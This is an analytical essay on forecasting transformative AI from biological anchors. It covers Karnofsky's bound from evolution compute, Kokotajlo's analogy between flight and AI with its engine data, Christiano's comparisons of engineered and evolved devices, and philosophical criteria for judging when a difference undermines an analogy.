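Shimi thought the bound from evolution was too loose to be useful for estimating dates. But as long as the amount of training compute people can afford grows exponentially, even a huge ratio of compute can correspond to a fairly small number of years.

Suppose that the largest training run in 2020 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP. From there to 10^41 is a factor of about 3 × 10^17, or 17.5 orders of magnitude. Suppose also that cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms together add half an order of magnitude a year, which means that feasible training grows about 3.2-fold annually. Then

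years needed = 17.5 / 0.5 = 35

and an evolution-sized run becomes feasible in about 2055.

At this rate, an error of three orders of magnitude in the bound moves the date by six years. Figures for evolution's computation run from Cotra's 10^41 to the 10^45 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a ten-thousandfold difference that changes the date by only eight years. If AI needs a million times less compute than evolution, the date from the bound is twelve years too late. A forecaster would want a more precise estimate, but someone who had expected AI to take several centuries would still learn a lot from the bound.

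The result depends heavily on the growth rate, which comes from economics and engineering rather than biology. Epoch AI reports that Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and spending to double every two years after 2025. Together with her rate of algorithmic progress, these give growth of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which would stretch the 35 years to about 45. She also expected faster growth up to 2025, which would shorten the wait. Her limits on later growth would lengthen it, since she assumed that prices would level off after falling by six orders of magnitude and that spending on a training run would not exceed 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Growth since 2020 has been faster than she assumed.

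The date is insensitive to mistakes about evolution only while compute is growing quickly. If growth slowed to a tenth of an order of magnitude a year, an error of three orders of magnitude would shift the date by thirty years instead of six.

A project also needs inputs other than compute, such as data, a suitable training environment and a good enough team. Each route to transformative AI becomes available when its last input does, and transformative AI can arrive by whichever route is available first. An upper bound on compute therefore gives an upper bound on the date only if the other inputs for some route are ready by the time that much compute is available.

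Another commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought this was the weakest part of the case. The commenter argued that developers were lucky that huge amounts of written text already existed for language models to learn from, and that nobody knew what data would teach a system to do transformative work. Someone answered that a company with $10 billion to spend on compute for one run could spend another billion on 2,000 professionals at $100,000 a year for five years, who would build training environments and collect data. The first commenter replied that this works for tasks like translation, where it is obvious what to collect. They said transformative tasks are harder, and a forecaster can't assume that money will solve the problem.

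Karnofsky had already accepted that it might be prohibitively difficult to give an AI system enough attempts at the key tasks. He answered that there would be several decades to solve this, and very strong incentives to do so once compute was plentiful. That's a reasonable expectation, but it is a judgement about research and business, and it doesn't follow from taking the minimum over routes. The upper bound on the date is therefore less certain than the upper bound on compute.

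### Karnofsky's probabilities in 2021

In 2021, Karnofsky combined the compute estimates with informal judgements of this kind. He gave a probability of transformative AI by each of three years, and the range of answers he could sympathise with.

| Year | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

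He could imagine concrete ways it might happen by 2036. One was a feedback loop in which profitable AI products attract investment, the investment improves algorithms and chips, and these lead to more profitable products. But every case he had heard required several uncertain things to go right. For example, if long-horizon training were necessary, there would probably not be enough compute, and fifteen years might be too short to assemble the data and environments.

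The report suggested that by 2060 developers would be able to afford nearly the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, with models ten times the size of a human brain. They would also have had about forty years to work on everything else, roughly the time between the Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s, and his essay. By 2100 they could afford as many computations as all the animals in history had performed. His forecast therefore reaches the bound from evolution considerably later than the illustration's constant growth rate would.

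His probabilities are lower than these arguments might suggest. He would be at least mildly surprised if there were no transformative AI by 2060. On most subjects, he says, mild surprise at something not happening would mean that he gave it a 60% to 65% chance, but here he lowered the figure to 50% because he thought that such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof.

A date with a 50% probability is a median, and a 67% probability by 2100 is far from a guarantee. His "bounding" is therefore looser than a mathematical upper bound. He uses the compute estimates to argue that some probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2060, are hard to defend, while leaving room for a wide range of others.

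The method is also much better at countering confidence in late dates than confidence in early ones, because if C is no more than 10^41 FLOP, it could still be 10^26. Some people, like Yudkowsky, expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, and in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky accepts that the report gives them no positive argument for changing their minds. He offers the report mainly to people who start from the intuition that transformative AI is far off and can safely be ignored.

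## The case that a difference must be shown to matter

Karnofsky's argument protects an upper bound against differences that lower the compute requirement. The third view, which applies to any kind of estimate, is that most of the differences people list between brains and neural networks should hardly change a forecaster's mind. Kokotajlo argued for this in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), nearly a year before Yudkowsky and Karnofsky's exchange. He was answering people who thought transformative AI must be far off because the human brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood.

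Kokotajlo begins with two invented characters, Shorty and Longs, who have the same argument twice, once about AI and once, in the late 1800s, about flying machines. Shorty says that brains are giant neural networks, so giant artificial networks should be able to match them. Longs replies that artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, while brains probably learn in some other way. Longs adds that a wiring diagram of neurons may leave out chemistry that matters, and that brains can grow new cells and recover from damage. Kokotajlo took this list word for word from a friend's objections to an early draft.

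The Longs of the 1800s had an equally good list of differences. Birds flap, whereas the machines of the day had propellers and fixed wings. A diagram of a bird's bones and muscles may leave out how air moves between the feathers. Birds also grow new feathers. People built aeroplanes despite these differences.

### Why the brain would look complicated either way

Kokotajlo argues that human brains would look the same even if transformative AI were easy, requiring only a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long.

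A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, so natural selection would favour instincts and specialised modules that gave a smaller brain the same abilities. A childhood ten times longer would give an animal more time to learn but make it more likely to be eaten before adulthood, which is another reason for it to be born with some of its behaviour. Evolution could find such refinements with little extra testing, since it was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations.

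Some of the brain's complexity may have nothing to do with ability. An animal with a highly capable but blank brain might not care about reproducing, so much of what evolution built into our brains may be there to give us the right goals. People also generally find evolved things hard to understand, even when a simple machine does the same job. Kokotajlo found that flapping flight still had no comprehensive aerodynamic theory more than a century after the first aeroplanes.

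His argument is about evidence, so it can be put in terms of odds. Let E be the observation that the brain has important features that nobody can reproduce and that took evolution a very long time. By Bayes' theorem,

odds that AI is far off, given E = odds before E × P(E | far) / P(E | near)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Kokotajlo in effect claims that it is close to one, because people would observe E whether AI was near or far.

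Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster starts with a 30% probability that transformative AI is near. E is 99% likely if such AI is far off and 95% likely if it is near, a ratio of about 1.04. After learning E, the forecaster should lower the 30% to about 29%. If a critic instead found evidence six times as likely in the far case as in the near case, the 30% would drop to about 7%.

Making the list longer doesn't help much. Ten observations with a ratio of 1.04 each would bring the 30% down to 22% if they were independent, but they aren't. A forecaster who already knows that evolution makes complicated brains should expect to hear about more complicated features, so they learn little from each one.

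This reasoning only covers facts that evolution would have produced in both cases. A commenter on the post raised a possible exception. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human intelligence evolved in only one species, so intelligence may be much harder to find. Kokotajlo's point about the disadvantages of large brains suggests another explanation, that natural selection might rarely favour such a brain even if the design were simple. The likelihood ratio for human intelligence having evolved only once is probably above one, but it's hard to say by how much.

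### Necessary and hard to get

Kokotajlo doesn't reject every argument from a difference. He thinks a critic who points to some property X of the brain has to show two things:

1. Transformative AI probably needs X.
2. People probably won't work out how to get X soon after they have enough size and training time.

He defines "enough" compute as the amount needed to train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. This is close to the lifetime anchor before Cotra's adjustments, though he deliberately left open how to calculate it. He wants the critic to argue that X would stay out of reach even with several orders of magnitude more compute. An X that passes this test is therefore a good objection to a forecast based on one human lifetime. But it may not refute the bound from evolution, because that bound allows about seventeen more orders of magnitude of compute for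 finding X.

Many properties of birds fail the first condition. Aeroplanes didn't have to soar, flap their wings or take off from rough ground, and they used far more energy than birds do.

For the second condition, Kokotajlo gives reasons to expect a missing property soon after the milestone. Developers can use compute to search for better designs, more efficiently than evolution did, and they can borrow ideas from biology. They can also make the design problem easier by training larger networks for longer, which he thinks is arguably more important than search. If engines were a hundred times as powerful for their weight, people could fly in very crude aircraft. He claims that more designs work when power is plentiful, so people need less insight to find one. He accepts that some designs would still fail, as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have with any engine.

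Kokotajlo's own example of a crude aircraft was a mistake. He imagined a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip, kept steady by its low centre of gravity. A commenter explained that hanging the weight below the rotors doesn't stabilise a helicopter. Kokotajlo later admitted that the example contradicted the point he wanted to make, though he still thought the point was sound. The mistake is a small example of wrongly expecting brute force to solve a control problem.

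### Data efficiency

Kokotajlo applies the test to the fact that people learn from much less data than AI systems do. He starts with a bad version of the argument, in which data efficiency is very important, a person who learned as slowly as an AI system would be severely disabled, and transformative AI is therefore not near. He answers that a bird that wasted as much energy as an aeroplane would be disabled too, and would probably die quickly, yet aeroplanes work fine. The bad version shows that data efficiency matters to people, but not that AI needs it or that it will be hard to achieve.

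He then writes a better version himself, drawing on an argument of Cotra's. In this version, transformative AI needs data efficiency because of the jobs it would have to do. An AI system could learn call-centre work or truck driving from the plentiful data available, but automating these jobs wouldn't transform the economy. Transformative systems would have to do things like run companies, design new chips or write papers on AI theory. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes while gaining experience at such a job, and by the time it had enough, its skills might be out of date because the world had changed.

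To show that data efficiency will be hard to get, the better version makes several claims:

- Researchers have tried for decades without success.
- Larger networks do learn from less data, but if the trend continues, they will still need more than people do when they are a few orders of magnitude bigger.
- Evolution took so long to find efficient learners that a few orders of magnitude of automated search probably won't be enough.
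- Efficient learning doesn't seem to require a network the size of a brain. If researchers can't make small networks learn efficiently after decades of trying, they shouldn't expect to manage it with big ones after one more decade.

Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but wasn't persuaded. He had made up claims that would convince him if they were true, but he hadn't checked them and thought some were false. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency, or that learning to control them would take decades. Aeroplanes turned out not to need that efficiency, and people learned to control them quickly.

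The last of these reasons is the weakest, because it relies on the same analogy with flight that the critic is questioning. The others are factual disputes, which is an improvement on arguing about whether brains and networks are "very different". One commenter, for example, said that other kinds of learning algorithm, including probabilistic programming, were already as data-efficient as people. Probabilistic programming works backwards from observations to what could have produced them.

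Another reader thought EfficientZero had already refuted the claim that the problem would take decades. This system, from later in 2021, learned to play Atari games at around human level from about two hours of play, and the reader was struck by how simple its improvements were. It is a counterexample to the idea that researchers had run out of ways to make learning more efficient. But a video game gives a score within seconds and can be restarted without consequence, while the manager of a company may wait years to find out whether a decision was right.

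The critic also has to show that the system would still learn slowly once it is in use. A system could need an enormous amount of data during training and still pick up new tasks quickly afterwards. Its inefficiency would then make training more expensive without making the system useless. The better version of the objection mostly applies to systems that also learn slowly after training.

### Engines and the date of powered flight

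Kokotajlo supports the second condition with a history of engines. While writing his first draft, he guessed that the key variable for flight was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and that people had therefore built aeroplanes soon after engines matched bird muscle in this ratio. Halfway through the draft, he looked up the engine of the Wright Flyer, the Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane, and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to gather figures for other engines, mainly those built before 1910.

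The resulting graph shows the ratio improving over time, with powered flight arriving at around the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that Shorty would have been right about flight. Kokotajlo had heard that the Wrights succeeded because they studied birds, tested designs in wind tunnels and learned quickly from their failures. He now thinks this explains why they were the first to fly, but that engine progress determined the decade in which it happened.

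The data have several limitations. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines, though Kokotajlo thinks an exceptionally good one would have left some record. Most of the steam figures use the weight of the whole locomotive, so they understate the engines' power-to-weight ratios. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine was about half the locomotive's weight, which would double those ratios, but the two best steam engines don't need this correction. The figure for birds comes from the muscles of one species. Kokotajlo thinks the graph would look much the same if the average bird's muscles were twice or half as powerful for their weight.

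He also found that human muscle at its best has only about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The first aeroplane engines may therefore have been the first with a much better ratio than a person pedalling or flapping. Someone looking for a biological milestone could choose either bird muscle or human muscle, and the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about ten.

Kokotajlo chose his variable before he saw the data, so he can't have tried dozens and kept the one that fitted. But unlike a forecaster in 1880, he already knew when people first flew and that they had needed an engine to do it.

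The graph is better evidence for his claim that people worked out control soon after they had enough power than for his claim that a lack of power had delayed flight until then. If control had been as hard as the Longs of the 1800s feared, aeroplanes would have taken decades to appear after engines passed bird muscle, and they didn't. It is harder to tell whether engines had caused the delay, because the Wrights came to understand control at about the same time as a good enough engine became available. The aeroplane was invented only once, so the graph can't separate the effects of the two.

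Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive around the brain-and-lifetime milestone. He wanted someone to study many inventions with an obvious biological counterpart, and thought that if flight turned out to be typical, that would be strong evidence for short timelines.

### Fusion and the limits of brute force

A commenter suggested nuclear fusion as a counterexample. In this version, Longs says only stars are known to sustain fusion, so anyone who tries it with something smaller will face many unknown difficulties. Shorty says the key variables are temperature, pressure and control of the plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens. Shorty thinks a tokamak, which holds the plasma in a ring with magnets, should be enough, and that if the plasma escapes, engineers just need better magnets. By 2021, decades of work on tokamaks had not produced a power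 station.

Kokotajlo replied that control might be a key variable for AI too, and that he wasn't sure size and training time were the right variables. But he saw a reason to think AI was more like flight than fusion. An aircraft with more power is easier to control, whereas he guessed that a hotter plasma isn't. In AI, extra compute can make up for faults such as poor data efficiency. He said that this argument wasn't conclusive and that he knew little about fusion.

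Another reader, who expected transformative AI fairly soon, thought both of them had fusion wrong. This reader argued that progress does depend mainly on temperature and pressure, and that engineers have to go further than the sun does, because even a perfectly controlled ounce of the sun would produce very little power. The reader added that engineers can trade temperature and pressure against control, as in a hydrogen bomb. Kokotajlo deferred to this account and concluded that fusion wasn't a counterexample, since the sun isn't doing what a power station has to do.

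That defends Shorty's view that a few variables matter most, but it also shows how his forecast can fail. A forecaster who expected fusion power once machines matched conditions in the sun would have been much too early, despite choosing the right variables. Similarly, AI developers could match the brain's size and training time and find that transformative AI needs far more of both.

The same reader suggested a harder case for Shorty, tiny robots that copy themselves as living cells do. Suppose a company had a printer that could place every atom exactly, a thousand attempts, and no good idea of how to design such a robot. The printer would help researchers test their ideas, but it wouldn't obviously reduce the number of ideas they needed. A powerful engine does both, because it lets people test aircraft and also makes cruder ones fly. The reader was asking whether compute reduces the number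 of ideas needed for AI or only helps researchers test them.

Kokotajlo thought it did both, since AI systems run on computers and developers can test designs on them without building anything. The reader answered that compute spent on search isn't available for the models themselves. If a developer had just enough compute to train one brain-sized network for one lifetime, spreading it over a billion attempts would leave each with only a billionth of that amount. Kokotajlo pointed out that Shorty expects transformative AI shortly after the milestone, not at it. With three more orders of magnitude of compute, a developer could train a thousand networks at full scale.

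The reader said that if a thousand attempts were enough, making models larger must already have provided most of what was needed, or there hadn't been much to discover in the first place. Kokotajlo agreed. That left the question of how much "special sauce" AI needs, his term for the design features that the brain got from evolution and that size and training time don't supply. The argument from likelihood ratios only rules out inferring that AI needs a lot because the brain has a lot, so it leaves this question open.

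Kokotajlo also suggested a simple method, which was to spread the probability evenly between the largest training runs of the time and the evolution anchor. This gives almost 6% to each order of magnitude, which he said was about four times what Cotra gave to the region around the milestone. The reader objected that each route should have its own distribution, centred on where it is likely to succeed. For instance, an evolutionary search with only ten or a hundred agents has almost no chance of working. Kokotajlo accepted this for evolutionary search but defended the even spread as a first approximation, because any list of routes may leave some out.

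### Comparisons of evolved and engineered devices

One of the adjustments in Bio Anchors draws on a wider set of examples. They come from *How Much Worse are Human Engineered Artifacts than Evolution*, an informal document that Alexander credits to Paul Christiano and whose table he reprints in *Biological Anchors*. It estimates how much more energy or mass human devices need than their natural counterparts for the same performance. For example, a dialysis machine draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages roughly 170 watts. Christiano guesses that kidneys use about half a watt, a few hundred times less.

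| Device | Natural counterpart | Measure | Device's performance, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy cost | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy cost | 1–2 worse |
| Solar panel | Photosynthesis | Efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar panel | Photosynthesis | Time to repay its energy cost | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Liver | Time to repay its energy cost | 2 worse |
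| V100 (a chip used for AI) | Brain | Computation per watt | 1–2 worse |
| V100 | Brain | Energy to manufacture | 4 worse |
| Light sensor | Eye | Performance for a given power | 3–4 worse |
| Locomotion | Animal movement | Energy cost | 2 worse |

Christiano estimates that human devices are typically two to three orders of magnitude less efficient, with manufacturing costs adding another two to four. He found the gap surprisingly small and consistent. But the rows in his table range from ten times better to ten thousand times worse, and some are especially rough. His detailed calculations give about three orders of magnitude for energy storage, not two, and about five for manufacturing a V100, not four. For locomotion he has only notes, such as that one robot arm weighs 20 kilograms and lifts 5, while a human arm weighs 4 and lifts 20.

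He didn't choose the devices at random, and the sample favours problems that engineers have been able to solve. He wrote that he would like a more representative sample, though he wasn't sure what that would mean. He left out most liver functions because nobody understands them well enough to copy them, and noted that this may be true of exactly the hardest things biology does. Hardly anyone has tried to build artificial versions of many other organs, because a version a hundred times less efficient would be useless to a patient.

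Some of these examples meet Kokotajlo's first condition and others don't. Dialysis machines keep people alive while using hundreds of times as much energy as a kidney, so they didn't need to match its efficiency. Efficiency is necessary when a hundredfold loss would make a device useless.

A list of successes isn't enough to support Cotra's use of the comparison. In making a tenfold allowance for less efficient engineering, she assumes that gaps in other fields are evidence about the gap in intelligence. One critic of Bio Anchors found it hard to see why such different fields should show a similar gap at any given time, and suggested repeating the comparison for 1950 or 2000. Christiano's historical notes suggest that the gap wouldn't be constant. He estimates that computation per watt improved about a thousandfold between a processor of 2000 and the V100, while the price of solar panels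 has fallen a hundredfold since the 1960s. Most of his comparisons also measure energy, whereas Cotra needed to know how much computation a given level of intelligence takes.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, planned a more systematic study. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) announces the project but lists no results. The project's case study of flight (AI Impacts, 2020) compares two animals with ten machines on two measures of energy efficiency.

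The first measure is how far a flyer can carry each kilogram of its weight on one joule of energy. The wandering albatross manages about 2.2 metres, a Boeing 747 about 0.6 and the monarch butterfly about 0.2. In 2022 the researchers added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft that manages about 112 metres. Before then, the albatross had led the aircraft in the comparison by a factor of between three and four. The Zephyr leads the albatross by a factor of about fifty. The second measure is distance per unit of energy, regardless of the flyer's weight, and on this measure the butterfly outperforms the Zephyr by a factor of about 200.

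AI Impacts treats all this as weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve, because the sample is small and neither the animals nor the machines were optimised only for these measures. Kokotajlo cites the group's figures to support his claim that aeroplanes are wasteful compared with birds. On the first measure, this is clearly true of the Wright Flyer, which was about fifty times less efficient than an albatross, but much less true of a 747 and false of the Zephyr. It took engineers about a century from the first aeroplane flights to build an aeroplane more efficient than a bird.

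## What makes a difference relevant to an analogy

Everyone in this dispute relies on some idea of which differences matter. Kokotajlo's test covers only properties of the brain that AI might lack. Philosophers of science have looked for a criterion that works for any analogy, and researchers in AI and statistics have formalized parts of the answer. They had other cases in mind, such as medical trials and used-car prices, but their criteria also apply to evolution and AI.

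### Essential differences

Philosophers often sort the features of an analogy using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between source and target, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of features of the source that the target may or may not share. For example, evolution and AI research both try many candidates and keep the ones that do better (positive), but evolution relies on mutation and reproduction while developers use gradient descent (negative). The forecaster wants to know whether 10^41 FLOP, which Cotra estimates was enough for evolution, would also be enough for AI research, and this is part of the neutral analogy.

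In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed conditions for accepting an argument from analogy in science. The two cases must have observable similarities, and in the source those similarities must be causally connected to the feature the scientist wants to infer. The known differences must also not include any of the source's essential properties or causal relations. By "essential" she meant, roughly, that a property has a close causal connection to the known similarities. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction using an analogy to flowing fluid. The total amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and this is central to the theory of fluids. Hesse thought the analogy stopped being acceptable once physicists discovered that the total amount of heat can change.

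Her condition excludes trivial differences, but she applied it without considering what conclusion the analogy is meant to support. The encyclopedia entry points out that rectangles and boxes differ in many ways that seem essential, yet this is no reason to reject every analogy between them. The same problem arises with analogies to evolution. A point estimate and an upper bound compare the same two systems, so a test based only on the systems has to accept both or reject both.

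In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha requires an analogy to have a "prior association", a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the inferred feature. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which means that no known difference removes something the connection depends on.

Bartha's account works well for rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha advises writing out a proof for rectangles and checking whether each step has a counterpart in three dimensions. One proof uses the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The same is true of three positive numbers, and the square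 of a box's volume is the product of the areas of the three faces that meet at a corner. The proof therefore carries over, so the extra dimension doesn't undermine the analogy.

Under this test, unlike Hesse's condition, a difference can be relevant to one of the two claims about evolution and not the other. Any large difference in efficiency between evolution and researchers undermines a point estimate, but it undermines the upper bound only if researchers are less efficient.

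A difference can even make an analogy's conclusion more likely. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But freezing temperatures make it harder for life to survive, so the microbes are stronger evidence for life on Mars then than for life there now. Judging the analogy by overall resemblance would lead to the opposite conclusion.

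Bartha justifies his criteria only for arguments that a hypothesis is plausible enough to investigate, not for arguments that it has a particular probability. The analogy with evolution could therefore satisfy his criteria without supporting Cotra's 90%.

### Rules about what determines what

In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), Davies and Russell ask what background knowledge would make an analogy logically valid. In their example, Bob and John own the same model of 1982 Ford Mustang. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too. But if John's car is red, that is no reason to think Bob's is. The cars are equally similar in both cases, so the amount of similarity can't explain why only the first inference is good.

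The explanation is that a car's make, model, engine, year and condition determine its value but not its colour. In symbols, a set of features F determines a feature G if, for any two things x and y,

F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y)

A buyer can know this rule without knowing what any particular car is worth, and so still needs to look at John's car. A buyer with a complete price list would not need the example. The rule also settles which differences matter, because if F determines G and the two things have the same F, no other difference between them can affect the inference.

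Davies and Russell show this with a program that must infer the native language of Jack, a British man who is six feet tall. The program has data on Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height, and Jill, a British woman who is two inches shorter. Giuseppe resembles Jack in more ways, but the program has a rule that nationality determines native language, so it ignores Giuseppe and infers from Jill that Jack speaks English.

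The rule about nationality has exceptions, and the program leaves out the Swiss. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) introduces uniformity, a statistical counterpart of determination, for inferences that are only probable.

Suppose a forecaster tried to write such a rule for the compute needed to produce intelligence. The list of determining features would have to include at least:

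- the abilities that the system must have;
- how much the search improves the system with each trial;
- what the search has to start with;
- how well the environment rewards the right abilities.

Evolution and AI research differ on every item, so the forecaster can't use the rule to infer that they need the same amount of compute. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint, that the amount of compute needed depends on what researchers know.

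An upper bound needs a different kind of rule, which gives a direction. Suppose Bob's car has 20,000 fewer miles on it than John's but is otherwise the same. If lower mileage never makes a car less valuable, Bob's car must be worth at least $3,500, even if nobody can say how much more. Similarly, let the compute requirement C depend on features q_1 to q_m, each scored so that a higher score never raises C when the others stay fixed. Then

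if q_i(AI research) ≥ q_i(evolution) for every i, then C(AI research) ≤ C(evolution)

The forecaster doesn't have to know how much each feature matters, but needs to get the direction of each one right and not overlook any on which AI research does worse, because even one worse score means the rule no longer applies. If Bob's car has lower mileage but a dented door, a buyer has to estimate how much each affects the price before saying which car costs more. Similarly, the forecaster would have to estimate each feature's effect in orders of magnitude and add them up.

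The rule itself still has to be justified. The Stanford entry objects that people often reason by analogy because they don't know all the relevant features, as when researchers test a drug on animals. In such cases, justifying the rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. Davies and Russell also left open how people or programs should learn these rules, though they suggested some methods, such as looking for a pattern across many instances. That method can't be used here, because human-level intelligence has evolved only once.

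### Marking where two populations differ

Statisticians face a similar problem when they run an experiment in one population and want to predict the result in another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) give a method for deciding when the result carries over. They draw a diagram of what causes what, then mark each variable that may work differently in the two populations. Any unmarked variable is assumed to work the same way in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the task as deciding "whether commonalities override differences".

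Their main example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the result for New York is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and do(x) means that the experimenters assign treatment x. The formula averages the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighting each group by its share of New York's population.

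To see how this works, suppose that 80% of younger patients and 50% of older patients recover when they take a drug. If 70% of patients in Los Angeles are younger, the overall recovery rate there is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

If only 40% of patients in New York are younger, the rate to expect there is

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%

The age difference does change the answer, but it doesn't prevent the inference, because the researchers have measured it.

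Suppose New York's doctors also prescribe the drug more often. That affects who normally takes the drug, but not what it does to patients who get it in a randomised trial, so the researchers can ignore this difference. Finally, suppose that New Yorkers eat differently and that diet may change how well the drug works within each age group. Nobody has measured this effect, so the researchers can no longer defend the 62%. If only 30% of older New Yorkers recover, for example, the true rate is 50%. Simply listing age, prescribing and diet as differences between the cities would not show how differently they affect the estimate.

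If the researchers knew that the New York diet sometimes helps recovery and never hinders it, they could still conclude that at least 62% of patients will recover. Pearl and Bareinboim note that assuming that an effect always runs in one direction can justify conclusions that their general method doesn't allow.

They also show that whether a difference matters can depend on its cause. New Yorkers might do better on a test of language skills because they learn those skills younger, which has no bearing on the drug. Or they might do better because they are older, and age may change how they respond to the drug. The cause matters in the same way when a forecaster considers that GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes of reading. If language models need that much text to learn what a person learns, that is a reason to expect a higher compute requirement. But developers may also have used so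 much text because it was cheap and they wanted the model to know about everything, which would be weaker evidence about what human-level ability requires.

In the extreme case, every variable in the diagram has a marker, so there is no reason to think the two populations share any mechanism, and nothing learned about one can help with the other. This is the formal version of saying that evolution and AI research are too different to compare, and it is a strong claim because it applies to every mechanism. Pearl and Bareinboim explain that people prefer to warn about differences rather than state what two populations share because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". Warning about differences seems prudent, while an explicit assumption invites criticism. This fairly describes the forecaster's position, but it doesn't support the assumption that researchers search at least as well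 as evolution.

The method can't produce an adjusted figure for AI as it does for New York, because nobody has run evolution as an experiment with different search methods or environments. A forecaster can still use a diagram to show where evolution and AI research may differ and which assumptions the inference needs.

### The extrapolator's circle

To place the markers correctly, a forecaster has to know something about the target. This creates a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). People reason from a source because they can't study the target well enough directly. But to show that the source is a good guide, they seem to need detailed knowledge of how the target works, and if they had that, they wouldn't need the source.

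One way to avoid the circle is to assume that the source and target are alike unless there is evidence against it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this would make the inference easiest to justify in complete ignorance, because the less anyone knows about the two, the fewer differences they will know of. Trott also sees no reason to assume similarity rather than difference by default. Assuming that two systems are too different to compare is therefore no better a starting point.

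The circle is hard to escape because differences can occur at several levels. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) distinguishes differences in how much of a factor is present, how strongly it acts, and whether the causal connection exists at all. Smaller classes may help students more where teachers are better, and a researcher can adjust for teacher quality, just as Pearl and Bareinboim adjust for age. But suppose extra lessons help students in one place, while in another, classmates look down on anyone who takes them and marks fall as a result. Adjusting for the number of extra lessons would then make the prediction worse.

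Cotra's tenfold allowance for less efficient engineering also adjusts an amount. It improves the estimate only if computation contributes to intelligence in much the same way in brains and AI systems, which Yudkowsky doubts.

Steel's own solution is to compare the two processes only at stages where an important difference is likely, especially late stages that the effects of any earlier difference would have to pass through. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments didn't find this effect in mice, and researchers couldn't ethically run the experiment on people. Researchers instead compared how the three species process the poisons. The first phase is similar in all three, but in the second phase mice make the poisons harmless very effectively, while rats and humans don't, so rats were the better guide to the effect on humans.

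Researchers also found that aflatoxin attached to DNA less in rats than in human cells. Trott suggests that the effect in rats might therefore be a lower bound for people. Here a known difference between the species supports an inequality, as in the argument from evolution. Trott cautions that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals, which may explain part of the difference.

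Khosrowi thinks Steel's method is less useful for predictions. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed liver cancer, so the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. Someone who predicts the effect of a new policy can't observe either the policy or its results in the target population. Khosrowi argues that in such cases numerical data from the target can't show that the two populations are similar enough, and suggests looking at qualitative evidence as well.

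AI forecasts are predictions of this kind. Cotra could compare how much computation AI and evolution needed for skills like vision and motor control, but these are early stages at best. A comparison using systems close to transformative AI would be the most informative. Once such systems exist, though, forecasters can measure directly how their abilities grow with compute, so the analogy with evolution will be much less useful by the time it can be checked well.

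An upper bound partly avoids this problem, because defending it takes much less knowledge of the target than defending a point estimate does.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

The difference critics mention most often, between natural selection and gradient descent, is a good test of these criteria. The table lists the questions someone would have to settle to decide whether it matters.

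| Criterion | Question to settle | For a point estimate | For an upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | Is the search method among the causes that link computation to intelligence? | Yes, so the analogy fails | Yes, so the analogy fails |
| Bartha | Does the argument depend on the two methods being equally efficient? | Yes | No, only on gradient descent being no worse |
| Davies and Russell | Does the search method help determine the compute required? | Yes, so no inference follows | Yes, so the forecaster needs a rule with a direction |
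| Pearl and Bareinboim | Can the difference still affect the requirement after adjusting for what people have measured? | Yes, unless someone measures the saving | Yes, but it does no harm if it only lowers the requirement |
| Steel | Can anyone check this before transformative AI exists? | Only on tasks that both methods can already do | Only on such tasks, but the size of the saving needn't carry over |

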